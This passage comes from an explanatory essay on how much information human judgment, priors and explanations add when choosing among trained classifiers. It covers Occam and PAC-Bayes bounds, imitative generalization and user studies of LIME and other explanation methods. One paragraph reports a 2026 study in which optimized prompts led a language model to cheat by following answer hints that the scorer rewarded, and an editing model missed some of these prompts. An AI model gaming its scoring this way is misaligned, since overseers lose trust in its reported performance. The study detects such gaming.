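The information must also be about deployment accuracy. A judge who knew every candidate's held-out score would contribute nothing in the ten-feature pool, where the scores are all the same. In other pools, a misleading score can lead to a worse choice. Mroueh describes earlier experiments in which engineers optimized language models to score well on a trained stand-in for human preferences. As the models moved further from their starting point, their quality eventually fell by the standard the stand-in was supposed to represent.

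For real networks, the limit depends on the stress test. Among the 50 ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained, accuracy on pixelated photographs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve, one bit can add at most 2.8 points on that test. On the brightness test, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points, one bit can add at most 0.35 points. Identifying one copy out of 50 takes at most log2(50), or 5.6 bits, so even a perfect judge could expect to gain at most 6.7 points on pixelated photographs.

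These limits apply to average gains, and guaranteeing a gain takes more bits. The theorem implies that an average gain of g points takes at least 0.72(g/σ)² bits. Raising the average by one point on pixelated photographs could therefore take as little as 0.13 bits, whereas restricting the choice to copies at least one point better than the mean takes about 1.6 bits.

### Diminishing returns and the best candidate available

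Because the limit grows with the square root of the information, doubling the gain requires four times as many bits. In the table, the best possible rule gains 5.7 points from the first bit and 0.6 from the sixth. According to *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case and its Application* (2024), in quite general settings the highest expected payoff from a given amount of information is a concave function of that amount, so each further bit adds no more than the bit before it.

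That describes the best use of information, and particular methods can behave differently. Ruling out misleading features one at a time adds 2 points of accuracy per bit until none is left. The returns can even increase. Suppose one of 1,024 candidates has an accuracy of 92%, the others have 80%, and the chooser keeps halving the pool without discarding the good one. The first halving adds about 0.01 points to the expected accuracy, and the tenth adds 6.

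The chooser can't be more accurate than the best candidate in the pool. With ten bits, the theorem's limit for the ten-feature pool would be 18.2 points, implying an accuracy of 98%, but no candidate exceeds 92%. The chooser reaches the best candidate's accuracy with six bits, and further information about the same pool does not improve it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument about recruiting in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*. If only one person in 2^k passes all the tests, an employer has to examine about 2^k people to find one. Testing everyone in the world would provide only about 34 bits and could not find anyone better than the best person alive. Training, he argued, does not have this problem. The effort to teach several independent skills is roughly the sum of the efforts for each, while the number of people an employer must search through is the product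 of the numbers for each.

If a trained classifier has an even chance of using each of k misleading features, independently of the others, an engineer needs about 2^k training runs to get one that uses none of them. That is 64 runs for six features and about a million for 20. An engineer who knows what the features are might instead remove them from the training photographs, which takes 20 corrections for 20 features. Selecting among trained classifiers makes sense when good ones are reasonably common or when nobody knows how to change the training.

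### From bits to labels

A labeled example from deployment also supplies bits. In the simplest case, a pool contains a perfect classifier and rivals that err on a share e of the inputs. The perfect classifier gets a labeled example right with probability 1, and a rival with probability 1 − e. By Turing's rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds that a candidate is perfect by 1/(1 − e), which is −log2(1 − e) bits of evidence. A wrong answer rules the candidate out.

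The number of labels needed to clear a whole pool follows from this rate. Let the pool have N candidates, and let somebody draw n labeled examples independently from the inputs that matter. A candidate with an error rate of at least e answers all n correctly with probability at most (1 − e)^n. There are no more than N such candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most N(1 − e)^n. To bring this down to a small number δ, it is enough to have

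n = [log2 N + log2(1/δ)] / [−log2(1 − e)].

Textbooks call this result the Occam bound. A rule that someone can write down in b bits is one of at most 2^b rules, so a shorter description means a smaller N and fewer labels. The numerator is the number of bits needed, including an extra charge for confidence, and the denominator is the number of bits that each label supplies. (With unequal prior weights, the charge for a candidate is log2 of one over its weight, instead of log2 N.)

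For a pool of 1,024 candidates, log2 N is ten bits, and that many bits of labels reduce the expected number of bad survivors to at most about one. Reducing the chance of any bad survivor to 5% takes another 4.3 bits.

| Error rate of the bad candidates | Bits per label | Labels for 10 bits | Labels for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.152 | 66 | 95 |
| 1% | 0.0145 | 690 | 988 |
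| 0.1% | 0.00144 | about 6,930 | about 9,920 |

If the bad candidates have a small error rate e, one bit is worth about 0.69/e labels. A person who supplies one bit by inspecting the candidates saves about 7 labels if the bad candidates err on a tenth of inputs, but about 690 if they err on one input in a thousand. Human judgment therefore saves the most labels when errors are rare.

The error rate in these formulas is measured on the distribution that supplies the labels. Every candidate in the ten-feature pool has an error rate of zero on the two clinics' photographs, so no number of those labels can replace even one bit of judgment. A few exceptions in the clinics' data would change this only slightly. If a candidate that relies on the ruler misclassified one clinic photograph in 10,000, it would take about 41,600 labeled photographs to provide six bits of evidence against it.

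Labels from deployment are far more useful, though the pool has no perfect candidate there. Suppose the question is whether a certain candidate has an accuracy of 92% or 80%. A correct answer is evidence for 92%, with a weight of log2(0.92/0.80), or 0.20 bits. A wrong answer weighs log2(0.08/0.20), or −1.32 bits. If the true accuracy is 92%, the average weight per label is

0.92 × 0.20 − 0.08 × 1.32 ≈ 0.08 bits.

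Six bits therefore cost about 75 labels, and a single bit of human judgment is worth 12 or 13.

Seventy-five labels would not settle the choice, because 80% is only the middle of the pool and the closest rivals are the 96 candidates with 88% accuracy. A label gives only 0.012 bits of evidence for distinguishing 92% from 88%, so getting six bits against those rivals takes about 490 labels. The evidence per label falls roughly with the square of the difference in accuracy, so confirming a small improvement takes many labels. Each label gives more evidence if the evaluator chooses inputs on which the candidates disagree instead of drawing them at random.

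A guarantee for all the candidates at once takes even more labels. When no candidate is perfect, the standard bound for a finite pool says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's accuracy is within √([ln N + ln(2/δ)]/(2n)) of its score on n labeled examples. A margin of 2 points for 1,024 candidates with 95% confidence requires about 13,300 labels by this formula. This worst-case figure ignores how similar the candidates are, so a real evaluation could need far fewer. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that bounds based on mutual information resemble these classical ones, in which the margin shrinks as the square root of a measure of complexity divided by n.

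### Can one bit do the work of many?

This accounting seems to conflict with everyday experience, in which a small piece of information can have enormous effects. Wentworth opened a debate about this by conjecturing that an agent that observes one more bit about its environment can steer the outcome by at most one more bit. He defined steering as communication. Someone gives the agent a random goal, the agent acts, and the amount of steering is how many bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome.

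The conjecture is false. A counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message but is locked with a random 50-bit password. The agent submits a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the message goes through; otherwise the output is zero. An agent that has not seen the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so it transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that has seen the password transmits all million bits, so observing 50 bits adds about a million bits of steering.

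A one-for-one limit does hold for the uncertainty an agent removes. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd studied controllers that try to make a system's state less uncertain, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. They compared controllers that observe the system first with controllers that act blindly. An observing controller can reduce entropy by at most the best blind controller's reduction plus the mutual information between the observing controller and the system's initial state. Whether one bit of information can add more than one bit therefore depends partly on whether we measure the variety of outcomes an agent can produce or the uncertainty it removes.

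Choosing from a fixed pool lacks the feature that makes the password so powerful. The person choosing can already take any of the 1,024 candidates before learning anything, so information does not make new outcomes possible. It only helps the person to tell which candidate to take. The chance of success then has a strict limit. Let p be the share of good candidates and q the probability that the chosen one is good. If the chooser starts with no preference among the candidates, then the mutual information in bits satisfies

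I(T; A) ≥ q log2(q/p) + (1 − q) log2[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The right side is the divergence between a success rate of q and a success rate of p, and it can't exceed the information in the choice that produced the difference. When success is certain, q is 1 and the choice must carry at least log2(1/p) bits, which is the definition of bits needed. No method can guarantee a good candidate from the ten-feature pool with fewer than six bits.

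Fewer bits can still raise the chance of success a great deal. With one bit, the formula allows q to be as high as 31%, compared with 1.6% for a random draw. A chooser would reach this by knowing a good candidate about three times in ten, which provides six bits, and guessing the rest of the time, which provides almost none.

The password example assumes that the chooser starts with no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Suppose the six misleading features all come from the surroundings of the lesion and the four reliable ones from the lesion itself. Suppose also that the chooser knows one group is entirely reliable and the other entirely misleading, with even odds on which is which. A single yes-or-no answer, "the surroundings are misleading", then reduces the 1,024 candidates to the 16 good ones.

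The answer to the final question supplies only one of the six bits of narrowing. The other five come from the knowledge about groups, which raises the chance that a candidate that ignores the surroundings is good from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2. The agent with the password had a similar advantage because it already knew how the lock worked. Anyone who credits all six bits to the final question will overestimate how much such questions can help a chooser without that background knowledge. If the belief about the groups is wrong, the same answer may lead to a bad candidate.

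The comparison with a password is closer when the pool is not fixed. An engineer who learns that the surroundings are misleading can crop them out of every training photograph and train again. The new pool may contain classifiers that use lesion features no earlier candidate had learned, and neither the old ceiling of 92% nor any formula based on the old pool's spread would limit the gain in accuracy.

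## Writing down a prior before looking at the data

In the example with two groups of features, five of the six bits came from what the chooser believed before asking any question. A prior expresses such beliefs as probabilities. Before looking at the data, someone gives each candidate classifier a probability of being the one to use, and these probabilities add up to 1.

### Probabilities as code lengths

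Every prior corresponds to a code. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague which candidate to use by sending a string of zeros and ones, and they have agreed on a string for each candidate. The colleague can tell where a message ends if no string is the beginning of another. The string lengths must then satisfy Kraft's inequality: the sum of 2^(−length) over all the candidates is at most 1. Short strings are therefore scarce, and giving one to a favored candidate makes other strings longer. The best code for a given prior uses about −log2 P bits for a candidate with probability P, so a candidate with probability 1/8 takes three bits.

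The default prior for the ten-feature pool gives all 1,024 candidates the same probability. Each takes ten bits to encode, one per feature to record whether the candidate uses it. A dermatologist might distrust the six features that happen to be misleading, and give each a 29% chance of belonging in the right classifier instead of 50%. Leaving out one of these features then takes −log2(0.71), or 0.5 bits, and including it takes 1.8 bits. A good candidate leaves out all six, so its code length falls from 10 bits to 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 bits.

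The number of bits that an expert's prior supplies is

log2 [P_expert(good) / P_default(good)],

where P(good) is the total probability of the good candidates. The dermatologist's prior gives 1/128 to each of the 16 good candidates, or 1/8 altogether, while the default gives them 1/64. That supplies three of the six bits needed. A dermatologist with the opposite suspicions, who gives each misleading feature a 65% chance of belonging, lowers the total to 1/512. This costs three bits and leaves nine to find. A candidate drawn from the first prior has an expected accuracy of 85%, and one drawn from the second has 76.5%, compared with 80% under the default.

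One success doesn't show that an expert knows anything, because a guess can also supply three bits. Over many problems, though, guessing loses bits on average. If a guesser's prior multiplies the good candidates' share by 1.5 half the time and by 0.5 the other half, it gains 0.58 bits in the first case and loses 1 bit in the second, an average loss of 0.21 bits per problem.

### Bounds that charge for code length

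The Occam bound in the previous section charged every candidate log2 N bits. The weighted version charges each candidate its own code length. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n labeled examples, every candidate h satisfies

error(h) ≤ observed error(h) + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n)).

Here error(h) is the candidate's error rate on the population that supplied the examples, and observed error(h) is its error rate on the examples. The term ln(1/P(h)) is the code length in nats, and ln(1/δ) grows as the required confidence rises. The proof divides δ, the allowed probability of failure, among the candidates. For a single candidate fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its observed error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to candidate h's share, δP(h), and solving for t produces the bound. The shares add up to δ because the probabilities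 add up to 1.

If a candidate makes no mistakes on the examples, the previous section's formula for the number of labels still works, with the code length in place of log2 N. The two dermatologists give a good candidate code lengths of seven and thirteen bits. Ruling out an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence then takes 75 labels at seven bits and 114 at thirteen, compared with 95 at ten bits.

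The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") covers someone who spreads the choice over several candidates. After seeing the data, this person picks a candidate at random from a distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

average error under Q ≤ average observed error under Q + √([D(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n)).

D(Q ‖ P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between the final distribution and the prior. The other logarithm accounts for the confidence level. If Q puts all its probability on one candidate, the divergence is that candidate's code length. If Q spreads its probability over a set of candidates in proportion to the prior, the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the set's share of the prior, and this equals the number of bits needed, converted to nats.

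Both bounds require a prior that does not depend on the training data. Otherwise an engineer could find the best-scoring candidate, give it a probability of 1 and claim a code length of zero, despite having searched 1,024 candidates. In terms of codes, the colleague must be able to decode the message without having seen the data. (The section on reuse applies the same requirement to test data.) An engineer may use some of the data to design the prior, but must then compute the bound from the rest.

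These bounds hold for any prior fixed in advance, even an absurd one. In the ten-feature pool, a prior concentrated on candidates that use the ruler would give them the tightest guarantees, though only for clinic photographs. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that when a hypothesis reproduces the labels exactly, its total description length reduces to its code length under the prior. The prior alone therefore determines the choice among candidates that all fit.

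### The no-free-lunch dispute

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no prior is better than any other on average over all possible worlds. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, a world is one way of assigning labels to a finite set of inputs, and all worlds are equally likely. An unseen input is then equally likely to have any label, whatever the training labels are. With two classes, every algorithm, including one that uses an expert's prior, gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

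Lattimore and Hutter reply that treating all worlds as equally likely is itself a prior, and an implausible one. Under that prior, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Almost all of the worlds are also random, meaning that no description of their labels is much shorter than a full list.

Lattimore and Hutter prefer a prior from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff's prior gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so worlds with short descriptions get most of the probability. Under this prior, some algorithm does better than chance. They call that result extremely weak, but they also prove a more useful one about an algorithm that picks the simplest labeling consistent with the training data. If the true labeling takes K bits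 to describe and the m training examples are a small random sample of all the inputs, its error rate on the other inputs is at most about 2K/m, ignoring constants. For a labeling of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 2%.

The random-sample requirement matters a great deal for deployment. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the label is the first digit. If the training data contain only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest consistent rule is "always 0", and it gets every remaining string wrong. A classifier trained only on clinic photographs could fail similarly on photographs taken elsewhere.

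Code lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes them by at most a constant, but Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in their bound to be around 100 to 500 bits, and the ten-feature pool needs only six bits. No program can compute the exact lengths. Even a perfect measure of simplicity might favor the wrong candidate, since "is there a ruler?" could well be a shorter rule than any description of malignant texture.

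Expert priors can therefore still be useful despite the theorem, but the reply doesn't identify one that works in deployment. A prior adds bits if it suits the problems people face, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### How strongly people prefer simple explanations

Researchers have measured people's preference for simplicity and compared it with the mathematical ideal. In preregistered online experiments, 202 people saw two shapes and ten dots scattered around a hidden point, and had to judge which shape contained the point. In one version, the shapes were a spot and a line. A line can account for dots in many more places, so an ideal reasoner chooses the spot when the dots lie midway between the two.

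The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to complexity, relative to the distance between the dots and the shapes. A weight of 0 means ignoring complexity, and 1 is ideal. The average weight was 4.66 for the number of dimensions, which varied in the spot-and-line version, so people there treated an ideal penalty of one bit as though it were nearly five. The average was only 0.23 for the size of the shape, and 1.12 and 2.21 for two other kinds of complexity. People whose weights were further from the ideal tended to be less accurate, most clearly in the spot-and-line version.

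Another 201 people were told to pick the shape closest to the center of the dots, a task in which simplicity is irrelevant. They showed much the same preferences, with average weights between 0.19 and 2.29, while neural networks trained on that task learned to ignore complexity almost completely. People evidently apply a simplicity prior without being asked, and it can be too weak or too strong by a factor of four or more.

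People can also find structure that is less obvious than the size of a shape. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) asked people of different ages and cultures to extend unfamiliar patterns after seeing very few examples. Even children without formal schooling probably discovered hidden rules rather than relying on simple associations. Neither set of experiments required people to judge which rule would still hold if the data changed, so they can't show how many bits a dermatologist's judgment would add.

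### Imitative generalization

In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to apply human priors to datasets too large for a person to study. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labeled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A neural network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", whereas a person would find it more plausible that the word refers to a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. The human labelers don't know the breeds, and the dataset is too complicated for them to work out the rules.

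The method searches for a set of written instructions, z, that would help them:

1. People compare possible instructions and judge which are more plausible. A model learns to predict these judgments, which gives a score log Prior(z).
2. People look at one photograph x at a time and judge how likely each breed y is, assuming that the instructions are correct. A second model learns to predict log P(y | x, z).
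3. A computer searches for the instructions that maximize log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the labeled photographs. People judge more examples as the search reaches unfamiliar instructions, and the models retrain on their answers.
4. People use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs. A final model learns from that sample and labels the rest.

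No person has to study the whole dataset, and each model only has to imitate people on the kind of input it trained on. The generalization from snow to grass comes from human judgment. The negative of the quantity in step 3 is a total code length, which is the number of bits needed to describe the instructions plus the number needed to describe the labels given those instructions.

If the two husky rules fit the labeled photographs equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior. A person who finds the dog rule 1,000 times more plausible than the snow rule adds about ten bits in its favor. But if the snow rule is slightly easier to apply, people using it might give the correct label a probability of 0.98, while people using the dog rule give it 0.97. Over 1,000 photographs, that small difference adds up to 14.8 bits, which is enough to outweigh the prior and favor the snow rule.

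The main open problem is what form z should take. Searching through long texts is difficult, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes gives the example of a blind labeler, who would need instructions for processing the image pixel by pixel. Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. People could then reject a "husky detector" that responds only to snow. But the notes might be wrong, and a snow detector mislabeled "husky" would fit the training data just as well.

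*Notes on Learning the Prior* records further doubts. Christiano originally imagined z as something much larger than a neural network, like a library that a model could summarize, but later concluded it would have to reflect the structure of the network. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, thought z would probably be the network's weights. People would then have to judge directly how plausible a neural network is, which is close to the problem the method was meant to avoid. Barnes said in a podcast interview that the researchers had no version in mind that seemed likely to work.

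Nobody appears to have built the full method since then, though later systems resemble parts of it. The closest is Ellis (2023), *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. A language model proposes rules in English to explain a few examples, a program computes how well each rule fits, and a prior tuned to human judgments rates how plausible each rule is. In one task, the examples are numbers up to 100, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64. The program computes fit as if the examples were drawn at random from the numbers the rule allows. "Powers of two except 32" allows six numbers and "powers of two" allows seven, so the first rule fits these four examples better by 0.9 bits. The prior has to outweigh that advantage for the system to choose "powers of two", as a person would.

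On a harder task with 112 logical concepts, the system came within 3% of human accuracy and did better than the language model GPT-4 alone. Tuning the prior was critical, because the untuned prior depended on a rule's wording rather than its meaning. In later work from the same group, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues had the system choose experiments to test its rules. However, these rules are only a sentence long, far shorter than the library Christiano first imagined.

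In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) left a language model's weights unchanged and had an optimizer rewrite its instructions to earn a higher score, so that what the system learned was stored as readable text. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a misleading feature, a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded the model for following it. When the optimized instructions led the model to cheat frequently, they usually described the cheating in plain English. Deleting those passages reduced the cheating and generally improved true performance.

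Such editing works like a crude prior that gives zero probability to rules the editor rejects. In these experiments the editor was another language model, and it sometimes missed problem instructions. For example, it missed one telling the model that it was "designed to interact with a grading script", which still encouraged the model to copy the hinted answer. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions scored as well as ordinary training of the weights, so some of what training finds may be hard to put into words.

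### Pricing a prior in labels

We can also measure a prior's value by the number of labels it saves. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) used language models in place of human experts. They asked the models to guess each feature's weight in a simple linear model and give a standard deviation for each guess, then combined the answers to 100 rewordings of the request. One task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, using a private dataset that the language models could not have memorized. With the elicited prior, the classifier needed about 15 labels to match the peak accuracy it reached with an uninformative prior, and it did so 220 days earlier in the study.

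In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) made a stricter comparison, testing priors elicited from a language model against the best of several standard priors that need no expert. They predicted New York City house prices using sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen. The elicited prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% with 20 labeled sales, by 2.2% with 50, and not at all with 100. On 18 other problems with 20 labels each, it clearly helped on six (by 1.7% to 7.4%), made little difference on eight, and did harm on four (by 8.8% to 57%).

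A formula from the same paper shows how a prior can help at first and do harm later. For features that are uncorrelated with one another, a prior beats having no prior on a given weight until the number of labels reaches

n* = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels, δ is the distance between the prior's guess and the true weight, and τ is the prior's standard deviation. If δ² is no more than 2τ², the prior helps at every sample size. With σ = 1, δ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, the prior helps for the first 14 labels and does harm after that. Raising τ to 0.4 removes the harm without changing the guess. Language models don't reliably give a correct τ. Their 95% intervals contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true weights.

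Asking more models didn't help much. Errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even across models from different companies, and averaging 20 answers from one model was no more accurate than a single answer. Adding up the bits from each answer would therefore count the same evidence more than once. Human experts who learned from the same textbooks may also make correlated errors.

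Much of the shared error arose because the models reported how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, rather than with the other features held constant. A dermatologist could make a similar mistake by answering, correctly, that rulers often appear beside malignant lesions. A prior built on that answer would favor the candidate classifiers that fail in deployment.

Mixing an expert's prior with the default limits the loss if the expert is wrong. In the ten-feature pool, an equal mixture of the two supplies 2.2 bits instead of three if the expert is right, and loses 0.8 bits instead of three if the expert is wrong. No equal mixture can lose more than one bit compared with the default. Zou and Liu's version also shifts weight toward whichever prior better predicts the labels. Across all their external tests, it was at most 7.5% worse than the best option in hindsight, while a rule that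 used the elicited prior either alone or not at all was up to 13.9% worse. In the ten-feature pool, only labels from deployment could shift the weights.

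## Asking people which classifier will generalize

People can supply bits by looking at trained classifiers and predicting which one will do best on new inputs, as well as by writing down a prior before they see the candidates. To measure how well people make these predictions, researchers show participants two or three classifiers, usually with an explanation of how each reached its answers, and count how often they pick the most accurate one.

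### From choice accuracy to bits

Suppose there are two candidates, either is equally likely to be the better one, and a judge picks the better one with probability a. The mutual information between the choice and the truth is then

I = 1 − H(a) bits,

where H(a) = −a log2 a − (1 − a) log2(1 − a) is the entropy of whether the judge is right.

With three candidates, the uncertainty starts at log2 3, or 1.58 bits. After the choice, H(a) bits of uncertainty remain about whether the judge was right. When the judge was wrong, it takes one more bit to say which of the other two is best. The choice carries

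I = log2 3 − H(a) − (1 − a) bits.

| Share of correct choices | Bits, two candidates | Bits, three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.58 |

These formulas assume that the candidates are equally likely to be best, which an experimenter can arrange by shuffling their order. They also assume that the judge is equally accurate whichever candidate is best and, with three candidates, that wrong choices are split evenly between the other two. If the errors follow another pattern, the choice carries at least as much information, because Fano's inequality shows that both formulas give the minimum for a given accuracy.

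Averaging over judges can hide information too. If half the judges are always right and the other half guess, their average accuracy is 75%, which converts to 0.19 bits. Someone who knows which judges are reliable gets one bit from each reliable judge and nothing from the others, an average of 0.5 bits. Similarly, a single judge who knows which of their own answers are reliable can provide more information than their average accuracy suggests.

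Small samples, in contrast, make the estimate too high. A person who guesses at random between two candidates 25 times can't be right exactly half the time, and any departure from half converts to a positive number of bits. Such a guesser averages about 0.03 bits, so values near that size may be due to chance.

### Two classifiers and the word "Posting"

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They trained two classifiers to tell whether a message came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. One learned from the original messages, which contain many misleading features. For example, the header word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are about atheism. The other learned from a version of the messages from which the researchers had removed many such features by hand.

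The original classifier scored 94.0% on held-out messages and the cleaned one 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%, so anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that generalized worse.

The researchers' explanation method, LIME, works on one message at a time. It deletes random sets of words, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The words with the largest weights form the explanation. Crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts saw both classifiers' explanations side by side. Each worker saw at most six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

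Each of the four conditions had 100 workers. The conditions combined two explanation methods, LIME and a simpler one, with two ways of picking the messages, either at random or to make the explanations cover many important words without repetition. Workers did well in every condition and best with LIME and messages picked for coverage. The paper gives their accuracies only in a chart, so the table below converts a range of possible accuracies. The last column applies the theorem from the section on what a bit is worth, with σ equal to half the 11.7-point difference between the classifiers.

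| Share of workers who choose correctly | Bits | Gain over a coin toss (points) | Limit from the theorem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

If the best condition reached 89%, a worker's choice carried half a bit of information and raised the expected accuracy on web pages from about 63.2% to 67.7%. The 67.7% is 10.4 points higher than the accuracy from trusting the held-out scores.

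All of these workers judged the same two classifiers. Their accuracy measures how easily people recognize header words as irrelevant to religion, and it could be very different for another pair. The study also had no group that chose without seeing explanations.

A simulation in the same paper tested many pairs of classifiers and was closer to a real candidate pool. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class's reviews and 20% of the other's, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They trained classifiers until they found pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user read a few explanations, marked any artificial features as untrustworthy, and chose the classifier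 whose predictions depended on those features less often. Over 800 runs, LIME again did best with the selected examples, especially when the user saw only a few. But the simulated user recognized every artificial feature, which a real person might not.

### Three image models with identical answers

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people to choose among three image classifiers that gave the same answer on every image shown. The classifiers' accuracies on ImageNet were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%, but participants saw only explanations marking the parts of each image that mattered most to each classifier's answer. Each participant saw explanations from one of four methods.

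After a first round of choices, a third of the participants discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chatbot that the researchers had trained for this purpose. Another third talked to the standard model underlying EMCEE, and the rest spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations. Everyone then chose again. The table shows the results for the EMCEE group. The gain is the expected accuracy of the chosen classifier, assuming wrong choices are split evenly, minus 70.7%, the average accuracy of the three classifiers.

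| Explanation method | Correct before | Bits | Gain (points) | Correct after | Bits | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80% | 0.66 | 9.4 | 92% | 1.10 | 11.8 |
| SHAP | 48% | 0.07 | 2.9 | 80% | 0.66 | 9.4 |
| LIME | 36% | 0.00 | 0.5 | 52% | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 20% | 0.06 | −2.7 | 44% | 0.04 | 2.1 |

The explanation method affected accuracy more than the conversation did. Across the three groups, people who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 76% to 80% of the time before any conversation, while people who saw LIME maps did little better than guessing. Talking to EMCEE then raised accuracy by 12 to 32 percentage points, while rereading changed it by at most 4 points in either direction.

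The results for integrated gradients show that people's choices can carry information without leading to a better classifier. Before the conversation, the choices in this group carried slightly more information than they did afterward, but they led to a worse classifier than a random pick would have. The three groups that saw this method started at 20%, 24% and 20% correct, or 16 correct choices in 75, where guessing would average 25. If the choices were independent, guessing would do that badly only about one time in 50. Someone who followed the participants' choices without knowing about this tendency would do worse than by guessing, but someone who knew about it could discard each participant's choice, pick at random between the other two classifiers, and be right 39% of the time.

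Each row of the table is based on five people who made five choices each, so the figures are rough. With 23 correct choices in 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 99%, or from 0.5 to 1.5 bits.

The researchers also kept only the images on which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, because they wanted to know whether people could understand an explanation that contained the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often explanations contain the answer. An ordinary held-out test can also rank these three classifiers without explanations, since it separates them by more than 12 points.

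### When explanations made little difference

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) reports no significant improvement even from explanations that revealed the answer. The 43 participants, who had some experience in machine learning, compared two classifiers meant to detect trains and buses, but one had learned from mislabeled pictures and detected cars, vans and trucks. Everyone first studied 32 example images with both classifiers' answers. About six people saw no explanations, and the others were divided among six conditions with different heat maps.

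In one condition, the researchers drew artificial "oracle" maps, in which the difference between the two classifiers' highlights always pointed to the right choice. A person who worked out the rule could have provided a full bit per question. Participants shown these maps were right 75.6% of the time (0.20 bits), compared with 67.8% (0.09 bits) for the group without explanations (p = 0.249). Comments from those who saw the maps suggest they interpreted them in many different ways.

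A popular method called SmoothGrad gave inconsistent results. People who saw its maps only while studying the examples were right 80.0% of the time, but people who also saw them during the test scored 48.9%. Neither result differed significantly from 67.8% by the study's strict threshold, which was adjusted for the number of comparisons.

This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. With groups of six, accuracy would have had to rise by about 18 points to be significant. Also, 12 of the 15 questions asked which classifier would be right about a particular image, and only three asked which one to deploy.

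In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study on the harder problem of noticing a misleading feature that nobody has mentioned. They planted features such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in training images, so that some classifiers came to rely on them. They asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants had heard about the possible misleading features.

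People who were not warned gave the defective classifiers a median rating of 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation, so the explanations made them less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects the right feature. When nobody tested for the planted feature, the TCAV scores of defective and sound classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. Heat maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting a planted feature in classifiers that ignored it.

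These ratings can't be converted to bits because medians don't show how often a person would rate a sound classifier above a defective one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view, that some explanations can reveal unknown misleading features. But it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a high score doesn't show that people would notice the feature.

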